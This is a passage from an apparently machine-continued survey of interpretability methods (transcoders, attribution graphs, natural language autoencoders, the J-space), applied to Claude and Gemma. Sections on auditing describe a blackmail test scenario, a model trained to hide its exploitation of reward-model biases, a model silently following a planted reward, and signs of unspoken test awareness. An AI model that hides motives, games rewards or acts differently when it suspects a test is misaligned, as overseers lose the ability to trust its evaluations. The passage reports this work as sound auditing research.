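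This helps because models often represent the same thing in several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in layer 1, and the graph's average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

However, the shorter cross-layer graph may be less faithful to the model. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph didn't show this. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of the computation.

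Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders explained more of the model's output through features, and less through error nodes, than per-layer transcoders did. On one example prompt, the share of influence on the output that started at the input rather than at an error node was 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 for per-layer ones. But when their largest cross-layer transcoder replaced every MLP block in a small 18-layer research model, without adding the errors back, the model's top prediction stayed the same in only about half of the test cases. The test used only cases where the original model had been right but less than 80% confident, so the figure would presumably be higher on easier text.

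Cross-layer transcoders also have far more weights. For the same number of features, the ratio of their decoder weights to those of per-layer transcoders is about half the number of layers in the model, or 17 for a 34-layer model. Open software has made them more accessible. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports training one with about a million features for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100 data-centre GPUs.

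### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features. In one case study, Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it computed its answer, 95.

The graph contains two main groups of paths that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, leading from features for numbers near 30 and numbers near 59 to features for sums of about 92. The other works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The last layers combine the estimate with the last digit to get 95.

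The combination feature is necessary because a feature adds up separate contributions from its inputs. Suppose a single feature detected sums equal to 5 directly. Its input would be p(first number) + q(second number), and it would fire whenever this total was positive. To fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) must be positive. But the same four terms make up p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4), so at least one of those totals must be positive too. The feature would then fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step in which some features respond to particular combinations of inputs, like entries in an addition table.

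To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of one group of features at a time in the original model, so that an activation of 3 became −3. Reversing the features for numbers ending in 6 weakened the features for the last digit of the sum but barely changed those for its approximate size. The model then answered 98 with high confidence. Reversing the rough-size features instead did not affect the last-digit path.

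These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate. In 98, only the last digit is wrong, as the graph would predict. The exact wrong digit is harder to explain. If the model got the 8 by adding 9 to itself, then by the same logic suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

The test is weaker for edges that connect two features directly. An edge already describes what the source adds to the target's input through frozen attention, so reducing the source while attention stays frozen is almost certain to lower the target by the expected amount. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the real test is whether later features and the output also change as predicted. They reversed activations instead of setting them to zero because smaller changes often had little effect, and they usually reported the range of layers where an intervention worked best.

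In a broader test on 20 prompts, they removed each feature in a graph, one at a time. The graphs' predictions of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. Graphs like the one for addition are therefore more reliable as a rough outline than as a list of exact effects.

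People also have to label the features, even in such a simple task. Working only from example texts, the researchers mistook the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that covers any sum ending in 5. They discovered the mistake only because they could run the model on all 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99. Most features, including those for pictures, have no such complete list of inputs to test.

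### Circuit tracing in Gemma 3

Yang and colleagues were, by their own account, the first to apply this method to a VLM. They chose the chat version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and trained a per-layer transcoder for each of its 34 layers. Their training data had 360,000 examples:

| Source | Content | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 text data | Text, 2,048 tokens each | 144,000 |
| ImageNet | Image and caption | 144,000 |
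| Cauldron | Image with question and answer | 72,000 |

Training took 30,000 steps of 12 examples each, enough to use every example once. It ran on eight H100 GPUs for about 60 hours, or 480 GPU hours.

They also trained transcoders on text alone and found that these left more variance unexplained in every layer. They suggest that visual information makes the model's representations easier to explain. But they measured each set of transcoders on its own kind of data, so the result might only mean that image tokens are easier to reconstruct than text. The comparison also doesn't show how badly text-only transcoders reconstruct image tokens, which is the more practical question.

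Once the transcoders are trained, computing a graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on one H100. Finding out what the graph's features mean takes much longer. A typical pruned graph has fewer than 2,000 features, and researchers need to see which images and texts activate each one. Collecting these examples for a graph of about 1,000 features took 20 H100 hours. Doing this for 24 such graphs would take as much compute as training all the transcoders.

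Using images as examples takes a lot of compute because each one fills 256 token positions, many of which add nothing new. General datasets may also contain few pictures of the relevant object. For a graph about a sea otter, the researchers added 30 photographs of sea otters, which made the features much easier to identify with almost no extra compute.

Features that respond to images are also harder to label, because the researcher has to work out what in the image made the feature fire on a visual token, whereas a word can be read directly. Yang and colleagues used attention rollout in Gemma's vision encoder to draw a heat map for each visual token, but they say the maps sometimes missed the relevant area. This is unsurprising, since rollout scored worse than a flat map on MAGMA.

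In the last step, human experts group features with similar meanings or effects into one node by hand and add up the edges between groups. The final circuit might have a "planet" group, a "Mars" group and the output, even though it represents hundreds of features. Anthropic's researchers also group features by hand. Grouping makes a circuit readable, but it also means two teams could draw different circuits from the same graph. The Gemma graphs contained many near-duplicate visual features, which Yang and colleagues think cross-layer transcoders might reduce.

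### Mars, Earth and a sixth finger

For their main intervention, Yang and colleagues gave Gemma the words "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars, then with a picture of Earth, and traced the circuit for each. Then, with the picture of Mars as input, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the visual features from the Earth circuit. The later features and the output changed to Earth.

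This intervention is a form of activation patching that transfers a few selected features instead of a whole hidden state. The result suggests that these features are enough to determine which planet the model names. A useful control would suppress the Mars features and activate features from a third circuit, such as one for Saturn. If the output then became "Saturn", it would be less likely that the model had merely defaulted to Earth as the most familiar planet.

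The Mars graph also contained features for rockets and space shuttles, although there were none in the picture. The sea otter graph contained features for sea lions, for animals with "sea" in their names and for the coastlines where sea otters live. These features show what the model associates with an image, even when those associations don't appear in the caption.

Yang and colleagues gave Gemma an image of a six-fingered hand and the text "The number of fingers in the image is", and the model incorrectly answered 5. In the graph, a visual feature for hands leads directly to features for the number five and then to the output. The model seems to have recognised a hand and recalled how many fingers hands usually have, without counting the ones in the image. The logit for "6" was no higher than those for unrelated digits, such as 7 and 1.

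Yang and colleagues give two slightly different explanations for the missing six. In the main paper, they suggest that strong hand features overshadow the model's ability to count objects. In the appendix, they attribute the error more to the vision encoder, because the graph contained no feature for six of anything, whereas other graphs had features for groups of three. A linear probe for counting fingers from the visual tokens could help distinguish these explanations, since its success would show that the encoder had passed on the information. They report no intervention on this circuit, so the role of the hand feature is a plausible but untested hypothesis.

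The absence of a "six" feature from the graph is not strong evidence either. An attribution graph includes only active features, but a feature can also matter because another one has suppressed it. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin". Features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. For Gemma, one could compare the six-fingered hand with a picture of six apples. If a "six" feature appeared for the apples, one could then look for what kept it inactive for the hand.

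Yang and colleagues also found that features responding both to images of something and to words about it appear only from around layer 20 of 34. In earlier layers, most features respond to either images or text, but not both. In at least one exception, a picture of an addition problem activated features for numerals in the lower layers.

This seems to conflict with Krojer and colleagues' finding that visual tokens already resemble words in context when they enter the language model. Both findings can be true, because a visual token can be closer to the state for "clocks" than to the state for any other word without activating the same individual features. Yang and colleagues may also have missed shared features in the early layers, where they had trouble interpreting features at all. The figure of 20 is approximate, because it comes from researchers' impressions of one model and no published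 count of shared features per layer supports it.

### Do the experiments show that the circuits are causal?

Yang and colleagues conclude that their circuits are "genuine causal mechanisms" that help explain how VLMs compute. The Mars experiment is causal in the sense that their intervention changed the output, but they ran all their interventions on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks.

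That version is a different model from Gemma. A transcoder can imitate an MLP block's output well on ordinary inputs but compute it in another way, so the two might react differently to a change. The small errors of 34 transcoders can also accumulate, as they did in Anthropic's 18-layer model. The experiment therefore shows that the Earth features control the answer in the replacement model, but not necessarily in Gemma itself. One could easily check this by leaving Gemma's MLP blocks in place and adding only the change in each feature, multiplied by its decoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues intervened on the original model in a similar way.

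The researchers also judged the results by eye. They give no success rate over many pairs of images and no comparison with random features, and they say the manual work makes such measurements difficult. A few successful examples can show that a method is worth using, but not how often it fails or whether another expert would have chosen the same features.

Finally, all the results come from one model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Gemma's bidirectional attention between visual tokens may have complicated the tracing. Text-only graphs have had more independent scrutiny, because several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have worked on replications and extensions published by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

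### Can a graph reveal a hallucination?

In May 2026, Damianos and colleagues published a second transcoder study of the same Gemma model. They trained smaller transcoders, with 40,960 features per layer, and an equally large set of SAEs for comparison. The transcoders appeared to be better at finding relevant image patches. Better reconstruction can't explain this, because the transcoders and SAEs both left about 5% of the variance unexplained.

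They then tried to use the shape of a graph to recognise hallucinations. They took 150 of Gemma's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a set of images and questions designed to provoke made-up answers. According to GPT-5, 50 of the answers were correct and 100 were hallucinated. For each answer, they measured five properties of the graph:

| Average | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
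| Steps in a path | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Layers a path covers | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Distance between a path's ends, in tokens | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of feature activations | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of the strongest feature | 5.0% | 5.3% |

Entropy is high when the total activation is spread evenly over many features. Hallucinated answers thus relied on slightly fewer features and on information from slightly nearer tokens. The differences are tiny, but Damianos and colleagues report that the last three are statistically significant.

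A simple classifier using these five numbers reached an AUROC of 0.68. Guessing should give 0.5 on average, but the study's random baseline scored 0.55, which roughly indicates how noisy results from 150 answers are. The classifier is too inaccurate to use as a hallucination detector, and Damianos and colleagues don't claim it can compete with existing ones.

The classifier could simply be detecting length if the questions that provoke hallucinations are shorter, or if Gemma answers them more briefly. Distance in tokens was the most important of the five properties, and it depends partly on the length of the question and the answer. Comparing the classifier with one given only those two lengths would show whether the graphs improve the prediction.

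Yang and colleagues' analysis of the six-fingered hand is more informative about a single error because it proposes a specific, testable cause. Damianos and colleagues' method can compare many answers without manual labelling, but a path five tokens shorter doesn't explain why the model made something up. Neither study intervened on a circuit to correct a hallucination.

Damianos and colleagues also checked whether each of their features has a single meaning. They report that only 4 of 40,960 features fired for just one token, while more than half fired for between 21 and 100 different tokens. Requiring a feature to fire for only one token is too strict, since a good "horse" feature should fire for "horse", "horses" and "pony". But it is harder to argue that features firing for hundreds of tokens have a single meaning, and 45 features fired for all 2,413 tokens in the test, so a path through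 one of them has no clear interpretation.

### What frozen attention leaves out

In the worked example, the last position gave 50% of its attention to the visual token with water in it. The graph used this number but didn't show what produced it. With attention frozen, researchers can trace what information moved between positions, but not why it moved.

The attribution graph doesn't show why the model attends to a particular token, and sometimes that is the whole explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows a direct connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. This is true but not useful, because it doesn't show how the model found the right word to copy. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter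 B in the question but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to deal with this. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of two hidden states: one at the position that receives information (the query) and one at the position that supplies it (the key). If SAEs split both into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

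score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + bias and error terms

Here a_i and b_j are the activations of the query and key features, the d vectors are their directions, and W_QK combines the head's W_Q and W_K. If a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3 and the product in brackets is 0.5, this pair adds 3 to the score.

For the second "Aunt", the important heads responded to a feature on "Sally" that means "name of an aunt or uncle". Other heads had put this information there earlier by attending from first names to titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." This closely matches the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found in small models. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature only where it entered the chosen heads' attention scores, the model predicted common aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to get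 this effect, possibly because other heads compensated when fewer were changed. When they froze attention in the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on the text of option B. The researchers tested this by suppressing the feature there and adding it to another option. But they couldn't determine how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid that part of the computation.

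In another case, the model answers yes to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and no if the colour is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. Surprisingly, they found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' input changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads behaved similarly when the model checked whether 18 + 5 equals 23.

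With 200 active features at each of two positions, this method has to consider 40,000 feature pairs for every head. It is also hard to work out which heads carry a connection, because the number of possible routes through the heads multiplies with every layer between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore put SAEs at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. This brings back the non-linear MLP blocks that transcoders were meant to remove, and makes those edges less reliable.

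A head may also attend to "Sally" mainly because every other word has a very low score. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for the other words but have no automatic way to identify which ones matter.

A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes another approach, multitoken transcoders, which imitate an attention block as well as an MLP block. Each of their features has its own mix of the heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues also tried these, but found that errors built up from layer to layer. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the few directions in a hidden state that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, presented at a 2026 conference, splits the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable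 components, including some for categories of meaning.

The missing explanation of attention is a serious gap for VLMs, because an image can influence the words of an answer only through attention. Veikherman and colleagues corrected some errors in two other VLMs by making them attend more strongly to the right object. A graph with frozen attention would trace such an error to whatever the model attended to, without showing that it should have attended to something else. Gemma's error on the six-fingered hand could be of this kind. If its last position attended too little to the visual tokens with the extra finger, the graph would look much the same as if the vision encoder had never registered the finger.

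## Training a model to describe activations in text

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features need labels, and the logit lens gives only single tokens. Some researchers therefore train a language model to describe a hidden state in sentences. Anthropic published its version, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026 and has used it to audit its models before release. NLA descriptions are far easier to read than attribution graphs but much harder to check.

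### Asking a language model about a hidden state

A language model can sometimes interpret hidden states without extra training. In Patchscopes, a method from 2024, researchers take a hidden state from one run and insert it into another prompt designed to elicit an explanation, such as "Tell me about X". The hidden state takes the place of X, and the model continues as it would after an ordinary word.

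Training gives better results. For LatentQA, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt trained a second model to answer questions about hidden states. They used conversations in which an instruction had fixed some property of the reply, such as its topic, so they knew the right answers. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who call such models activation oracles, improved them by first training them to reproduce the text that came before a hidden state.

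This kind of training may also explain some of the oracles' apparent success. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, an oracle can answer many questions by working out the nearby text and paraphrasing it. On three tasks where this couldn't help, oracles scored at or near chance. When asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem, the oracle produced the same few numbers regardless of the problem.

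Oracles also depend on someone asking the right question. If a model answers an English prompt in Russian, few people would think to ask whether it represents the user as a Russian speaker, and the question itself might lead the oracle to answer yes.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both problems by training on reconstruction, as with an SAE. An SAE turns an activation into a list of features, and an NLA turns it into English. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study:

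1. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the hidden state h in place of one token's embedding. It writes a description z of four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor reads z and produces a vector ĥ. It has only the layers up to the one that h came from, plus a learned linear map at the end.
3. Training adjusts both models to make ĥ closer to h.

The reconstructor has no access to h or to the original text, so any information it uses about them has to come from z. The training loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors. Because both are scaled to length 1, this depends only on their cosine similarity:

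L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² = average of 2(1 − cos(h, ĥ))

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. Because the verbalizer samples words, it can't be trained that way and learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely.

As an invented example, suppose a model has read "A cabin on a" and its hidden state is h = (0.6, 0.8). The verbalizer writes two descriptions:

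| Description | Reconstruction ĥ | Cosine similarity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Caption of a landscape, about to name a body of water" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| "Recipe, about to name an ingredient" | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Training would favour the first description because its error is lower, whether or not it is true. If "Diary of a fisherman, about to name a body of water" also led to (0.8, 0.6), it would receive the same reward.

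Plain copies of the model were a poor starting point because the verbalizer had never received a hidden state in place of a word embedding, and its descriptions were nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. For a text that stopped at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the model had to complete the name "Joseon". The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the hidden states, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. During the later reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to this initial style.

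The summaries are one model's guesses about another model's processing, and the researchers say these guesses introduce unknown biases. An NLA's main training needs no labels, but it starts from a model already biased toward certain kinds of description.

The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the unexplained fraction used for SAEs. After the supervised stage, NLAs typically explained 30 to 40% of the variance. The finished NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 explained 60 to 80%.

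### A rhyme planned in advance

Anthropic's researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes before it writes the line that ends with one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test on Opus 4.6, using a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the next line with "rabbit".

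To test whether this plan affected the output, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two vectors, and the researchers added the difference to the model's hidden state at the end of the first line:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

When the strength α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the intervention worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

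A vector made from text that repeatedly mentions mice might promote the word "mouse" even if the model hadn't planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and added the resulting difference vector. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

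Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) suggests a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that this state influences the choice of number, but not that it is a belief. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

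### Signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

NLAs helped researchers audit Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions named the eventual language well before the model wrote in it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. Anyone can check this faulty data without an NLA, so it is good evidence that the descriptions were a useful clue.

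It is harder to confirm that a model suspects a test when it doesn't say so. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so and didn't mention a test in its reasoning, but one NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each response and counted a transcript as test-aware if an automated grader found awareness in any of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% on a test of destructive actions in code, and below 1% in ordinary use of Claude's website. The rate measured from the descriptions was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and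 in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.

The "any of 50" rule makes the percentages hard to interpret. If the NLA and grader wrongly found awareness at one token in 200, they would flag 22% of transcripts by mistake (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). The low rate for ordinary use makes an error rate that high unlikely in general, but errors could be more common on tests, whose wording and format resemble the benchmarks that models read about during training. The grader counted one description as showing awareness although it only described the text as consistent with the format of SWE-bench. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage.

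Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to change how test-like a situation seemed to the model. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the NLA rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness moved the rate in the expected direction. So the NLA responds to something that distinguishes tests from real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this could be an artificial style or benchmark formatting, which the same manipulations would also change. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a test than for estimating how often Claude believes it is being tested.

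### Looking for a hidden motive

The auditing benchmark used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive, a variant of the model Marks and colleagues had trained for their auditing experiment. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases while hiding that it was doing so.

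An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting reward-model biases. Noticing a single bias, such as chocolate in recipes, wasn't enough. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. An SAE trained on the same general data gave features for single biases, including the chocolate one, but not for the motive behind them.

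This is a clear improvement, but an agent with an NLA still fails in at least 85% of attempts. NLAs gave no benefit when agents could search the pretraining text by itself, because a search for "reward model" quickly found the invented study. They helped when agents had all the training data, because the agents mostly searched data from the later stages and missed the pretraining documents about the study.

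The choice of layer also favoured the NLA in this test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on activations from just before the middle layer, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained on activations two thirds of the way through the model didn't mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its weights contained knowledge of the Oxford study. When a description mentioned the study, the information might have come from the hidden state or from the verbalizer's weights. An auditor can use the clue either way, but if it came from the verbalizer's weights, the description doesn't show that the model was using this knowledge while it wrote the recipe.

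### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The training loss does not require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the verbalizer could write phrases that only the reconstructor can decode. In early runs without the supervised stage, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

To look for such a code in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

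Invented details are a bigger problem. The description of the rabbit couplet included the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. Another description named a specific chronicle of Korea's Joseon dynasty, although the text was only about Korean historical records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and that training hardly changed their rate. Claims were more often true if they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

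Researchers can check these claims against the prompt, but they have no similar way to check claims about what a model intends or suspects, which is what an auditor usually wants to know.

Outside tests show that reconstruction can be a weak indicator of whether a description is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by giving its reconstructor two descriptions and checking which produced a vector closer to the real hidden state. When one description came from a different conversation, the correct one produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons. When the two differed in a single claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", the original did so only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. The false claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real hidden state by an average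 of 0.06 degrees, compared with about 24 degrees for a description of another conversation.

The single-claim test used only 35 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%. Denamganaï also assumed that the NLA's original descriptions were true, although NLAs often invent details. If "trademark" was already wrong in some cases, neither description should have had an advantage in those cases, which would push the result towards 50%. Even so, an average change of 0.06 degrees provides very little training signal for correcting a wrong detail.

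Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who trained two NLAs for the same model from different starting summaries. The one that began with implausible descriptions explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal version. But a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal version. The choice of starting summaries can therefore greatly change how an NLA describes activations while barely affecting how well it reconstructs them.

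In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones during the last 50 steps of training. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying the reward throughout training made them vague and full of hedges. The reward covers only claims checkable against the text, so it may not make claims about the model's intentions any more accurate.

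### Do the descriptions help predict behaviour?

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do if the input were different. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled it.

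Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether such edits to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. It did no better with an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE than with the transcript alone, and the result was the same for a second model. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA descriptions stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

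A small outside study, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, similarly concluded that NLAs can describe an influence on a model but don't show whether it changed the outcome. This is a serious limit for audits, because a description that mentions a test doesn't establish that the model would have behaved differently outside one.

NLAs did better at recovering information that a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small language model Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the text itself, under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. But the text contained the same clues, and Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at finding them without an NLA. The NLA also adds a trained model that writes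 hundreds of words about each hidden state, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

More training isn't always better for this purpose. All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rose during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the scores for book periods and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer fell. Perhaps the verbalizer replaced useful information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

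NLAs are also slow, because they write about 500 tokens for every hidden state. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the hidden states of neighbouring tokens to reduce the number of descriptions. Averaging helped reveal made-up facts that ran through a whole passage, but it hid a secret word that was mainly detectable at one position.

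NLAs can also help compare models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained for one model still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of explained variance. The study also applies NLAs to the difference between two activations to try to describe what fine-tuning changed.

### The J-space and the comparison with a global workspace

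In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the representations that a model is ready to express in words, without training a second model to describe them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the matrix of derivatives that attribution graphs also use. It measures an activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts, according to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a blog summary of the study.

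The effect is averaged over contexts because a direction can affect a word in one context by accident. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score for "France" by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 in three unrelated contexts, an average of 0.4. Another direction raises the score by 0.6 in one context and lowers it by 0.3 in the other two, so its average effect is zero. The first direction is a better candidate for a general representation of France. Unlike the logit lens, this method accounts for what the later layers usually do with an activation.

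Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space and compare it with the "global workspace" of neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic, and only a small part of its content becomes available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other flexible uses. The study tests for five matching properties in language models:

- The model can report what is in the J-space.
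- It can bring a concept into the J-space on request and keep it there.
- The J-space carries intermediate steps of reasoning that the model doesn't write down.
- Many different computations can use the same J-space content.
- Routine processing mostly works without the J-space.

The first property is weak evidence by itself, because the lens selects representations for their effect on words. The evidence for flexible use is stronger. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. The J-space patterns are also smaller in magnitude than other representations, so magnitude alone doesn't explain their large effect on reasoning.

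These results support a comparison of function, but they don't show that the model is conscious. Anthropic invited outside commentaries, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory that inspired the study. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings neither demonstrate subjective experience in Claude nor rule it out.

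### Text only, so far

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no test of NLAs on visual tokens. The studies by Bazzani, Mossing and Denamganaï used Qwen models that accept only text. Karvonen and colleagues applied an NLA to Gemma-3-27B, which accepts images, but used written conversations. The J-space results above also concern language tasks, so none of this evidence shows how well either method would describe part of a picture.

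An NLA might work on visual tokens to some extent, since LatentLens found that many of them resemble the hidden states of words in context. But a verbalizer trained only on text could also describe an image patch fluently but wrongly. A simple first test would be to measure how much of the variance in visual tokens the existing NLA for Gemma-3-27B explains, then check its descriptions against pictures with known contents. The pictures should include some that contradict common knowledge, such as the six-fingered hand. If the description mentioned five fingers, the number might come from Gemma's hidden state or from the verbalizer's own association of hands with five fingers.

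## Testing whether an explanation is correct

A natural language autoencoder can produce a false description that still leads to a good reconstruction. Heat maps, features and circuits can also score well on the measure a tool's designers chose without matching what the model computes. Researchers have no known correct explanations of a real language model to compare against, so they have to test explanations indirectly.

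### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the circuit they found in GPT-2 small. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. F(C) is the same average when mean ablation replaces the heads outside circuit C.

- A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so it performs about as well as the full model.
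- It is complete if the two also stay close under damage. For every set K of heads in the circuit, removing K from both should leave only a small gap between them.
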